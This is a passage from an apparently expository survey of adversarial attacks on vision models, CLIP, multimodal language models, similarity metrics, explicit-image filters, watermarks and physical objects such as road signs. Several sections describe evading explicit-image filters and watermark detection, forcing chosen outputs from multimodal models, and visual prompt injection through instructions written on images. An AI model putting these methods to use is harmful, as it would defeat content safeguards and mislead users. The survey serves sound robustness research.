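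The certificates don't cover blur either, and the evidence for defences against it comes from testing them with attacks. *NAPPure* (2025) describes a purification method for changes such as blur and patches that cover part of the image. When configured for blur that mixes each pixel with its neighbours in a 5 by 5 square, the method had a robust accuracy of 91.8% against adversarial blur over 3 by 3 squares and 86.9% over 5 by 5 squares. These figures, like those for earlier purification defences, are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. *NAPPure* claims that the method works only when the attacker's blur is no wider than the defence expects.

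## Attack experiments on other learned perception systems

Many newer perception systems learn from captions instead of labels, or output a sentence, a distance or an image region instead of a label from a fixed list. An attacker can still define a loss on the output and follow its gradient. But what counts as a failure differs between systems, so success rates are comparable only once failure is defined.

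### CLIP

CLIP has two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder that does the same for a phrase. Training on hundreds of millions of captioned images gave matching pictures and phrases similar embeddings. To classify a picture, a user writes one phrase per label, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP chooses the phrase whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification, because CLIP needs no training on those particular labels. Like an ordinary classifier, CLIP fails when it chooses the wrong label.

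Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, with "cat" at (1, 0), "dog" at (0, 1) and a photograph at (0.8, 0.6). The photograph's similarities to "cat" and "dog" are 0.8 and 0.6, so the predicted label is "cat". A perturbation that moves the photograph's embedding to (0.6, 0.8) changes the label to "dog". The same perturbation can also cause errors in any other system that uses the same image encoder.

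Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, measured zero-shot accuracy on 13 image datasets, using two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks. The table gives averages for the original encoder and for versions trained further on adversarial examples.

| Image encoder | Clean accuracy | At 2/255 | At 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
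| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* that attacks with a perturbation budget of only 1/255 reduced an undefended CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 59.7% to 1.2%.

TeCoA, an earlier method, trains the image encoder to match perturbed ImageNet photographs with the right ImageNet labels. This can distort the embeddings of things that ImageNet does not cover. FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced, uses no labels. It minimises

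$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\phi$ is the new encoder and $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ the original one. As in DINOHash's training, the target is the original network's output for the unaltered picture, so systems built on the old encoder can use the new one without retraining. The extra training took about 0.2% of the computation that the original CLIP needed.

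The averages combine very different results. At 4/255, the more robust FARE encoder labelled 74.4% of images correctly on STL-10, which has ten broad classes, but 2.6% on a collection of aircraft models. On PCAM, a set of medical images with two classes, its accuracy was at the chance level of 50% both with and without an attack. The attack had no above-chance accuracy to remove there, but the result still raises the average.

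*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) objects that making the image encoder resistant to small pixel changes also makes it less expressive, and advises against relying on adversarial fine-tuning alone. One alternative is to leave the encoders unchanged and correct each image's embedding at inference. Liu and colleagues report that a defence of this kind reaches 58.4% robust accuracy on ImageNet against pixel changes of up to 1/255, almost as high as undefended CLIP's clean accuracy. However, the defence averages over 32 random versions of each image, and its main test used only ten gradient steps. Similar random defences for classifiers failed under longer attacks that averaged the gradient over many random draws.

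The best-supported results come from adversarial training during CLIP's main training run. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder, ΔCLIP, this way on captioned images from the web. On ImageNet, it had 74.8% clean accuracy and 60.0% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best fine-tuned encoder in the same test had 42.5% robust accuracy. The leading classifier on RobustBench, trained on ImageNet's own labels, has 59.7% robust accuracy at 4/255, but this is only roughly comparable with ΔCLIP's result because the ΔCLIP test used 1,000 images and two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

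ΔCLIP had much higher robust accuracy on some narrower tasks, such as classifying car models, where it scored 88.0% against 12.7% for the best fine-tuned encoder. It did worse on satellite images, at 5.0% against 11.1%.

These defences protect only the image encoder. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) found that CLIP resisted small changes to both pictures and text only when both encoders were trained for robustness.

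### Multimodal language models

A multimodal language model answers questions about pictures in ordinary sentences. In LLaVA, an open model used in much of this research, CLIP's image encoder processes the picture and a language model writes the answer. There is no list of labels to check the answer against, so researchers define failure in several ways. They measure an untargeted attack on captions by how much it lowers CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption resembles captions written by people. A targeted attack may have to make the model produce an exact sentence, or only describe a different scene.

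Schlarmann and colleagues found that attacks with a budget of 2/255 reduced LLaVA's CIDEr score from 115.5 to 4.0 on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. In a separate test with the same budget, they tried to make LLaVA output each of six chosen sentences for 25 photographs, and all 150 attempts succeeded. In one case, LLaVA responded to a picture of a train with advice to sell stocks. Each of these attacks took 10,000 steps, and attacks with 500 steps succeeded much less often.

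With the image encoder replaced by a FARE encoder trained at 4/255, none of the 150 attempts to make the model produce chosen text worked, even with perturbations of 4/255. But untargeted attacks of the same size still made its captions worse, lowering their score from 102.4 to 40.9.

Wang and colleagues combined ΔCLIP with adversarial training of LLaVA. At 4/255, the resulting model scored 104.4 on COCO, compared with 116.6 on unaltered images. At 8/255, a version trained with larger perturbations scored 81.3, while LLaVA with a FARE encoder scored 30.4. This second stage of training depends on the first. When Wang and colleagues tried it on a LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, the model stopped working. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) also found that adversarially training a LLaVA with ordinary CLIP made it worse on both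 clean and altered images.

Malik and colleagues report that strong random transformations of the input image made an undefended model nearly as robust as the specially trained ones. The attacker knew the model's weights but not that the images would be transformed, so the test was not adaptive. The transformations are still useful against images made in advance for the standard model.

Attacks on commercial models usually rely on transfer from open encoders. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An attack succeeded if the model described the attacker's chosen scene instead of the one in the original photograph. The highest success rate was 97% when the attacker could first ask the target model about partly covered versions of the image, and 93% when the attacker sent it no queries.

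They report a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels for these images. This ratio is $20 \log_{10}(255/r)$, where $r$ is the root-mean-square change in pixel values on a scale of 0 to 255, so $r$ was below about 8. Changes of that size can be visible on a plain background but would not stop a person from recognising the scene.

Other 2026 studies found lower success rates with different attacks and models. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* reports 81% success on GPT-4o and 79% on Gemini 2.5 in a captioning test, with Claude 4.5 the most robust of the four models tested. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* reports about 67% on both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. That attack only had to make the model write a caption that CLIP scored as a poor match for the picture.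 The figure is somewhat uncertain because CLIP is itself easy to mislead.

Perturbed images can also weaken a multimodal model's safeguards against harmful requests.

### Learned measures of similarity

A measure of visual similarity takes two pictures and outputs a distance. There is no correct distance to compare it with, so researchers show people a reference picture and two altered versions and ask which version is closer to the reference. An attack succeeds if a small perturbation reverses the measure's choice in a case where it had agreed with people.

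In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used 12,227 such sets of three images, each with five out of five people agreeing on which version was closer. They perturbed the closer version to try to make the measure rate it as the farther one. The perturbation budget for projected gradient descent was about 3.8/255. The last two columns of the table cover only the sets on which the measure had originally agreed with people.

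| Measure | Uses a neural network? | Agreement with people | Judgements reversed by faint changes | Judgements reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | No | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | No | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| DISTS | Yes | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet version) | Yes | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG version) | Yes | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | Yes | 83.3% | 100% | 31% |

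A small perturbation can fool even a plain L2 distance, but it can reverse only comparisons that were already close, because it changes the distance by no more than its own L2 norm. LPIPS first passes the image through a trained network, which can amplify the perturbation's effect. DISTS also uses a network but was about as stable as the L2 distance under faint changes, so a learned measure need not be as fragile as LPIPS.

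The one-pixel results are less dramatic than they look, because the images were only 64 by 64 pixels. Turning one pixel from black to white in an image that small is a root-mean-square change of about 4 brightness levels, as large as the full budget of the other attack. The figures for faint changes probably understate the weakness. The search took 30 steps, each a thirtieth of the budget, so a pixel value could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction.

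The measures' robustness ranking changed when the perturbations were made on one measure and tested on another. WaDIQaM-FR, which had failed every time under direct attack, reversed only 9% of its judgements when the perturbations were made on LPIPS, while PIM-5, another learned measure, reversed 34%. A low transfer rate is therefore poor evidence that a measure is robust.

### A measure with a guarantee

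Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, built a similarity measure whose output provably cannot change much. Its network $f$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the embedding moves no farther than the image does, and every embedding has length 1. The distance between two images is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ to the first image changes this distance by

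$$|\langle f(x_1+\delta) - f(x_1),\, f(x_2)\rangle| \le \|f(x_1+\delta) - f(x_1)\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_2 .$$

For a choice between two versions $x_0$ and $x_1$ of a reference image, no perturbation of the reference smaller than

$$R = \frac{|d(x,x_0) - d(x,x_1)|}{\|f(x_0) - f(x_1)\|_2}$$

can reverse the answer. If the two distances are 0.3 and 0.1 and the two versions' embeddings are 0.5 apart, the certified radius is 0.4.

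LipSim is an image-similarity measure trained to imitate DreamSim, a leading measure that combines three networks, and then fine-tuned on human judgements. DreamSim agreed with people on 96.2% of choices in the NIGHTS test set, but on only 0.9% after an attack with an L2 budget of 2. The same attack reduced LipSim's agreement from 85.6% to 72.2%. On a 224 by 224 image, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 2, spread evenly, changes each colour value by about 1.3 steps out of 255.

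The proof guarantees much less robustness than the attack results suggest. For the same version of LipSim, certified accuracy was 62.9% at a radius of 0.14 and 11.2% at 0.42, while accuracy under attack was 82.9% at a budget of 0.5. Its true robustness at such budgets could be anywhere between the certified and attack results.

Adversarial training gave better results, though without a guarantee of robustness. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used the distance between CLIP embeddings as a similarity measure and attacked the reference image at 4/255. Ordinary CLIP's agreement with human judgments on NIGHTS fell from 87.2% to zero. After adversarial training with TeCoA, the same encoder scored 92.3% on unaltered images and 81.9% under attack. The most robust version of LipSim scored 32.8% under the same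 attack.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, but here it raised accuracy, probably because the training suppresses non-robust features. These features help a classifier predict labels but do not help predict which pictures people find similar. The same encoders lost clean accuracy when Croce and colleagues used them to label ImageNet photographs.

The gain in robustness also depended on the test set. On the small, distorted image patches that Ghildyal and Liu used, the best robust encoder agreed with people on about 30% of choices under attack, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

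### Filters for explicit images

A service can use embeddings to filter explicit images by finding the most similar image in a labelled collection and copying its label. Croce and colleagues tested this with an attacker who had the image encoder but not the labelled collection. Changes of up to 8/255 reduced the share of explicit images recognised from 91.6% to 4.2% with ordinary CLIP, and from 92.2% to 75.0% with a FARE encoder. Further training on human similarity judgements raised the share recognised under attack to 78.8%, but lowered the share recognised without an attack to 85.0%.

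They ran a similar test on a filter that the makers of LAION-5B, a large public collection of web images, had used to clean the collection. The filter, a small classifier on top of a CLIP encoder, recognised 99.6% of unaltered explicit images. It recognised 28.2% of altered ones when the attacker knew only the encoder, and none when the attacker knew the whole filter.

Combining this filter with a robust encoder raised the share of altered explicit images recognised to 91.0%. But when the attacker altered harmless images to get them classified as explicit, the combination labelled only 9.3% of them correctly, compared with 56.4% for the robust encoder alone. As with a hash's match threshold, a change that makes evasion harder can also make it easier to cause false alarms.

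### Faces, objects and regions

A face recognition system typically compares the embeddings of two photographs and reports that they show the same person if the distance between the embeddings is below a threshold. Like a perceptual hash, it can miss a true match or accept a false one. Altering a photograph to match a specific other person is the counterpart of forcing a hash collision.

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. It can miss an object, detect one that isn't there, mislabel one or put its box in the wrong place, so researchers who report a single success rate for an attack have to specify which of these errors count.

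A segmentation network labels every pixel, for example as road, car or sky, so its output can be partly wrong. The usual score is the overlap between the predicted region and the true one, divided by the total area they cover together. If the true road covers 80 pixels, the network marks 100 and 60 are in both, the score is 60/120, or 0.5. An attacker can add up the loss over all pixels and follow its gradient, as with a single label. Croce and colleagues describe segmentation networks, like classifiers, as extremely brittle under imperceptible perturbations, and name adversarial training as the main defence that works across vision tasks.

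### Generated images and watermarks

Some detectors of AI-generated images look for traces the generator left behind. These detectors are two-label classifiers, so the gradient attacks described earlier apply to them directly. An attacker usually only needs the detector to label a generated image as real.

Other detectors look for a watermark, a hidden code that the generator or publisher added to the pixels. European Union law requires providers of image generators to mark their output in a detectable way, but sets no robustness threshold for the mark. A watermark detector can miss a mark or report one that is not there.

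The second failure can be common without any attacker. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, found that the standard detector for every version of TrustMark, an open watermark, reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images. They recommend checking for the specific expected code. If a code had 100 bits and an unmarked image matched each bit with probability one half, requiring 74 correct bits would keep the false-match rate below one in a million. An attacker would then have to flip 27 bits of a marked image to hide the mark.

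Kazempourradi and colleagues cite work by Jiang and colleagues in which chosen perturbations evaded watermark detection with less visible change than ordinary compression or blurring. They also cite a proof by Zhao and colleagues that an attacker can remove invisible pixel-level watermarks. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested watermarks against ordinary processing such as resizing and compression, so a high score in their benchmark does not indicate resistance to an attacker.

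Small, unintended differences in how two kinds of processor convert colours also changed some watermark bits. Adding a watermark changed the codes of 62.0% of images by more than the match threshold of the ISCC, a perceptual hash with an international standard. A publisher who uses both can avoid this mismatch by computing the hash after adding the watermark.

### Results compared

| System | Output | Budget | Undefended, clean → attacked | Best defended, clean → attacked |
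|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP on ImageNet (Wang and colleagues) | Label | 4/255 | 76.6% → 0% | 74.8% → 60.0% |
| LLaVA on COCO (Wang and colleagues) | Caption, CIDEr score | 4/255 | 121.7 → 4.4 | 116.6 → 104.4 |
| LLaVA on VQAv2 (Wang and colleagues) | Answer to a question | 8/255 | 71.5% → 0% | 69.5% → 52.4% |
| GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy) | Description | Root-mean-square change below about 8 steps | Up to 97% of attacks succeed | Not reported |
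| Similarity on NIGHTS (Croce and colleagues) | Closer of two images | 4/255 | DreamSim, 96.2% → 0.5% | 95.0% → 87.2% |
| Explicit-image filter (Croce and colleagues) | Label of the nearest image | 8/255 | 91.6% → 4.2% | 85.0% → 78.8% |

The attacker had full access to the network in every row except two. In the commercial row, the attacker transferred adversarial inputs from other models, and in the last row, the attacker lacked the labelled collection. The commercial models may include undisclosed defences.

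### Scale and training data

More ordinary training data has not removed the weakness. The original CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, yet its zero-shot accuracy fell to zero under attacks that changed the input by at most 2/255. Versions trained on two billion captioned images did no better as similarity measures under attack. Model size alone does not seem to help much either. Among the robust encoders that Croce and colleagues compared, the largest matched human judgments less often under attack than smaller ones, although its initial training also used different data.

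The comparison of ΔCLIP with the fine-tuned encoders suggests that large-scale *adversarial* training has helped. But ΔCLIP is a larger network and takes larger images, so part of its lead may come from those differences. Malik and colleagues argue that training on images with captions matters more than scale alone. They found that encoders trained adversarially on captioned web images kept far more of CLIP's abilities under attack than those trained adversarially on ImageNet only. The two groups differed in network size and in the amount and type of data, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the three. CLIP's training already takes a lot of compute, and adding adversarial training takes even more, which limits further experiments.

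Whether newer commercial models look more robust depends on the attack. An older transfer attack, FOA-Attack, succeeded on 41.3% of images with GPT-4o but only 22.8% with GPT-5, according to *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*. Seven months later, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy reported success rates of up to 97% on a group of models that included GPT-5, which showed that the older attack had understated GPT-5's vulnerability.

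## Classifiers under ordinary changes, on real objects and in recorded attacks

Attack experiments measure the worst change that a search can find within a budget. In daily use, most changes to a classifier's input are unintended, such as those caused by a slight camera movement or the compression of an uploaded photograph. An attacker outside these experiments may need a change to survive being printed and photographed, but may also be free to make changes far larger than 8/255.

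### Shifts of one pixel

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested whether moving an image by one pixel changed its label. They tested six networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and did not search for a harmful shift. When they moved the crop taken from each photograph, VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet121 changed their top label for 5% to 14% of images. When they shrank each photograph and moved it on a black background, some networks changed their top label for almost 30% of images. The second test is less natural, because few training images have wide black borders, but people could not see the shift in either test.

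This is surprising because a convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere, so shifting an image ought to simply shift the responses. Azulay and Weiss trace the failure to the common practice of keeping the responses at only some positions to save computation. Suppose a filter responds only when a dog's ear is exactly at its centre, and the next layer keeps every second position. The response is kept if the ear falls on an even-numbered pixel and lost if it falls on an odd one. InceptionResNetV2, one of the six networks, keeps about one position in 60 in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 is certain to leave its output unchanged. Training on randomly shifted crops helps, but mainly for images that resemble the training images.

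Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, repeated the test on newer networks, using shifts in which one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters, as when a camera turns slightly. A random one-pixel shift changed the label for 2.4% of images with a classifier built on DINOv2 and 5.5% with ResNet-50. The worst one-pixel shift an adversary could choose changed it for 6.6% and 13.6%, respectively.

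DINOv2's internal features were less stable than its labels. When Shifman and Weiss used the features to find each image's closest match among about 1,300 photographs of the same class, some one-pixel shift changed the match for 38% of images. Many of those photographs are probably near-ties, so a small movement can reorder them, but the result still matters for any system that searches for images by similarity. They propose choosing a slightly smaller crop by a fixed rule that depends only on the pixels inside it, so that the original and shifted images usually yield the same crop. With DINOv2, this cut label changes under the worst one-pixel shift to 1.3% and lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 82.7%.

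### Noise, blur and compression

The standard test of larger everyday changes is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet photographs, including noise, blur, fog, pixelation and JPEG compression, at five strengths each. Networks are not supposed to train on these kinds of damage before the test.

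For each of the 15 kinds of corruption, the benchmark divides the network's error rate by AlexNet's. The average of these ratios is the mean corruption error. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%. On undamaged photographs, its error rate was 23.9% and AlexNet's was 43.5%, a ratio of 55%. The roughly three years of progress between the two networks had therefore helped much less with damaged pictures than with clean ones.

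A second score counts only the accuracy lost. Suppose AlexNet mislabels 80% of foggy photographs and ResNet-50 mislabels 60%. ResNet-50 makes fewer errors, so its first score is 75%, but fog lowers the accuracy of both networks by about the same amount, 36.5 points for AlexNet and 36.1 for ResNet-50. ResNet-50's actual average on the second score was 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet. Larger networks did better on both scores.

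Hendrycks and Dietterich also made short sequences in which a picture changes a little from frame to frame. When the picture slowly changed size, ResNet-18 gave neighbouring frames different labels 15.6% of the time.

Even light compression can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues tested a network on ImageNet photographs with heavy random noise. It labelled 57% correctly when they added the noise directly and 10% when they used the benchmark's published files, which contain the same kind of noise but are compressed. People have trouble seeing the difference between the two versions.

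### From random noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors in random noise and adversarial examples have a common cause. If the boundary between the right label and the wrong ones is flat, the formula from randomised smoothing gives the L2 distance from the original image to the nearest error. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, that distance is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 from the original, about 24 times as far. So even with a flat boundary, a classifier that gets 1% of noisy copies wrong has an error very close to the original.

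Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested how closely the flat-boundary prediction matches real networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. On ordinary, noise-trained and adversarially trained networks, the distance to that error was close to the prediction for most images. The match is looser for single images. For one panda photograph, the classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle", which implies an error at a distance of 0.25. A targeted attack found a "poodle" at 0.19, but an untargeted attack found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

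They also used a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If fewer than half of the noisy copies are errors, at least half of all the copies lie within a certain distance of an error, and the same formula gives that distance from the error rate. The theorem applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean image they were made from, so the claim about ordinary adversarial examples depends on the measurements.

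If the two problems are linked, testing with noise is an easy way to check a defence. Ford and colleagues found that several defences that had worked only by hiding gradients did not make classifiers more robust to noise. But the check can mislead. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, a defence other researchers had already broken, cut label changes under slight everyday alterations by 41% on a small version of ImageNet.

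The link is also weaker for other kinds of damage. Adversarial training helped CIFAR-10 networks with noise and blur, but at the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 55%, compared with 85% for an ordinary one. The adversarially trained network also did worse than the ordinary one on images with fog.

### Where current models stand

Newer models do much better on ImageNet-C, where lower scores are better. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a score of 19.6 for Meta's seven-billion-parameter image model of the same name and 24.1 for its predecessor, DINOv2. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, possibly on a different scale, but the newer models are clearly better.

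It is harder to say how much of this is robustness. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that today's web-sized training sets already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so ImageNet-C no longer tests how a model copes with something new. They made six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from tiles of other pictures or pasting stickers over it, and tested 58 vision models on 16 broad classes. One large model correctly labelled 99.8% of clean images, 88.2% of images whose brightness varied in a checkerboard pattern, 45.2% of mosaics and 24.6% of images with stickers.

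They also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best model roughly equalled the best person on three of the distortions and did far better on the other three. A few years earlier, people had been well ahead of the models. But the models made different mistakes from people, so the scores do not show that the models have learned to detect the same things people do.

Multimodal language models sometimes change their answers when an image is shifted slightly. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, moved 560 images sideways by 4 to 16 pixels and asked the same question each time. A single shift changed GPT-4o's answer 8% of the time, and at least one of the shifts changed it for 19% of images. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 7% and 17%. Many of the questions came in pairs designed to be hard to guess, which may make the answers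 less stable than on easy questions.

Both of those models are well behind the best of late 2026, but the problem also appears in a newer open model. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) found that at least one small shift changed Qwen3-VL-2B's answer for 16.8% of images. Larger models were more accurate but no steadier. Average accuracy can hide these changes, because shifts turned 694 right answers wrong but also 618 wrong answers right. The paper also reports that at least one of all the changes tested altered the answer for 37.6% of images, but those changes included rotations and misleading text written on the picture.

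*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests multimodal models on 49 kinds of damage and, much like ImageNet-C, scores their errors relative to those of a reference model. Qwen3-VL-30B had the best score on one set of questions, with 62.9% as many errors as the reference model. As with ResNet-50, much of such a lead can come from higher accuracy on undamaged images, and the ranking changed when the benchmark measured only how much accuracy each model lost to the damage.

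### Printed photographs and solid objects

An attacker in the physical world cannot set individual pixel values. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether faint perturbations still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They printed adversarial examples with changes of at most 16 steps on the 8-bit scale, photographed the pages with a phone under ordinary indoor light, and gave the cropped pictures to Inception-v3. The network still mislabelled a large fraction of them, although nobody had designed the perturbations to survive printing.

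They measured the loss with a "destruction rate", the share of successful adversarial examples that stop working after a transformation. If 80 printed images had fooled the network in digital form and 20 of them are classified correctly once photographed, the rate is 25%. The camera pointed almost straight at the page throughout, which is a gentle test of whether adversarial examples survive being photographed.

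*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed the same procedure with a newer phone and got a less favourable result for the attacker. Printing destroyed the ordinary perturbations, and the network labelled the photographs correctly. When the search for perturbations accounted for the printer and camera, changes of 2 to 16 steps reduced accuracy to zero in many cases. Differences in printers and cameras may explain part of the disagreement about ordinary perturbations, but both studies found that a faint change can survive printing.

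In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) set out expectation over transformation, the general method for making changes that keep working as viewing conditions change. The attack raises the network's average confidence in the target label over many simulated views, with different angles, distances, lighting and camera noise, whereas an ordinary attack raises it for one exact image. Each step computes the gradient for a random sample of views and averages the results. Attackers later averaged gradients in a similar way to defeat random defences.

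The researchers then 3D-printed an altered turtle and an altered baseball and photographed each 100 times from many angles. Inception-v3 labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59, gave another wrong label in 31 and labelled it correctly in 10. Before the alterations, it had labelled both objects correctly every time. Fooling the classifier from a wider range of views requires a larger alteration, which is easier to see.

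Other physical attacks make large changes, but only to part of the scene. Sharif and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames to fool face recognition. Kurakin and colleagues contrast this attack, which could make large changes only to the pixels on the frames, with their own, which could change every pixel slightly. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), by Eykholt and colleagues, reports that black and white stickers on a stop sign made a road-sign classifier give the attacker's chosen label in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

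*Adversarial Patch* (Brown et al., 2017) describes the most general of these, a printed picture that makes a classifier label almost any scene it appears in "toaster". The patch works better than a same-sized picture of a real toaster, but it has to be large. On a phone app that the researchers had not designed it for, it worked only when it took up a significant fraction of the image.

| Experiment | What changes | Visibility to a person |
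|---|---|---|
| Printed photographs (Kurakin and colleagues) | Every pixel, by at most 16 steps | Small: faint noise, if anything |
| Turtle and baseball (Athalye and colleagues) | Colours over the whole surface | Moderate, and larger for a wider range of views |
| Eyeglass frames (Sharif and colleagues) | The frames only, by any amount | Obvious, but glasses attract little suspicion |
| Stop sign (Eykholt and colleagues) | A few stickers | Obvious, but could pass for vandalism |
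| Patch (Brown and colleagues) | One area of the scene, by any amount | Obvious, and odd-looking |

Only the first of these changes is small by the standard of the earlier attack experiments. The glasses and the stickers are at best inconspicuous, depending on who is looking and what they expect to see. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) argues that anyone who inspects such an object can see the change, and proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera's lens instead, which requires access to the camera.

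### Moving cars and commercial systems

A moving camera captures a road sign at many sizes and angles within a few seconds. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu and colleagues argued that adversarial examples are therefore no concern for self-driving cars. According to the summary in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), they reasoned that physical conditions change too much as the car moves. Their argument concerned ordinary perturbations, and the turtle and the stickered stop sign soon showed that an attacker can prepare for changing views.

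Lu and colleagues then tested the stickered signs on standard object detectors, which were not fooled. A classifier receives a picture already cropped to the sign, whereas a detector has to find the sign in the whole scene, so an attack that fools a classifier may not fool a detector. The group's later paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), described patterns that did fool detectors.

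The evidence from cars on the market is also mixed. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving, even though the researchers had no access to its internals. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), by Wang and colleagues, is the first large-scale measurement of such attacks on commercial systems. Some published attacks worked every time against particular functions of some systems, but most did not transfer to commercial systems, and overall success was much lower than academic results had suggested.

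Wang and colleagues suggest that one major reason is memory. Many commercial systems remember a sign once they have recognised it, instead of judging each video frame afresh, so one clear view is enough. Suppose a car films a stop sign in 20 frames and an attack has an 84.8% chance of hiding the sign in each. If the frames were independent, the chance of hiding it in all 20 would be $0.848^{20}$, or about 4%. Memory helps an attack that makes a false sign appear, because the attack needs to succeed only once. Under the same assumption, an attack that works in 10% of frames would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real contrast is smaller, but a success rate per frame is clearly a poor guide to what the car will do.

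### Surveys, incidents and missing reports

Researchers ran all of the attacks described so far. Attacks by other people are much less well documented, and surveys of companies are one of the few sources. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations, and 25 of them said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners about attacks they had encountered and attacks they feared. The practitioners' concerns went well beyond altered images and included unreliable decisions and leaks of business information. Both samples are small, and people with an interest in security may have been more willing to take part.

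In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue from case studies that attackers get past learned systems with simple tactics. In one case, a commercial detector compared how web pages looked to find phishing pages that imitated well-known companies. It had trouble with pages containing changes such as cropped or blurred logos, which anyone can make with ordinary software.

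The American research organisation MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which includes a fraud that fits this pattern. From 2018, two people in China got past the face check of a government tax system by feeding it prepared video in place of the phone camera's picture, and they collected about $77 million through false invoices. They did not need a faint perturbation because they controlled the whole input.

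The small number of reported attacks does not show that attacks are rare. A filter that misses an altered image records nothing unusual, so successful evasions leave little evidence. Investigators may also be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary mistake. If a service classifies a million images a day with an error rate of 5%, it makes 50,000 errors a day, and 100 more caused by attacks would raise that total by 0.2%. A company that notices an attack has reasons to keep quiet, since publicity may harm its reputation and encourage imitators. Surveys also miss attacks that nobody detected. These gaps are not evidence that attacks with faint perturbations are common, but they leave the records too poor to estimate a rate.

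### Whether tiny changes matter

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) argues that anyone who justifies a set of attack rules on security grounds should give at least one realistic example of an attacker who has to obey them. The usual rules, which fix the starting image and set a tiny limit on the norm of the change, rarely meet this standard. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or take it down, and someone who wants to post forbidden material can often choose another picture or put a border around the one they have.

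An attacker can change a multimodal language model's answer even more easily, by writing instructions on the image instead of optimising a perturbation of 8/255. Rosenfeld and colleagues wrote short instructions in red across their test images, such as a demand to answer "No". For 92% of images, at least one of these instructions changed GPT-4o's answer.

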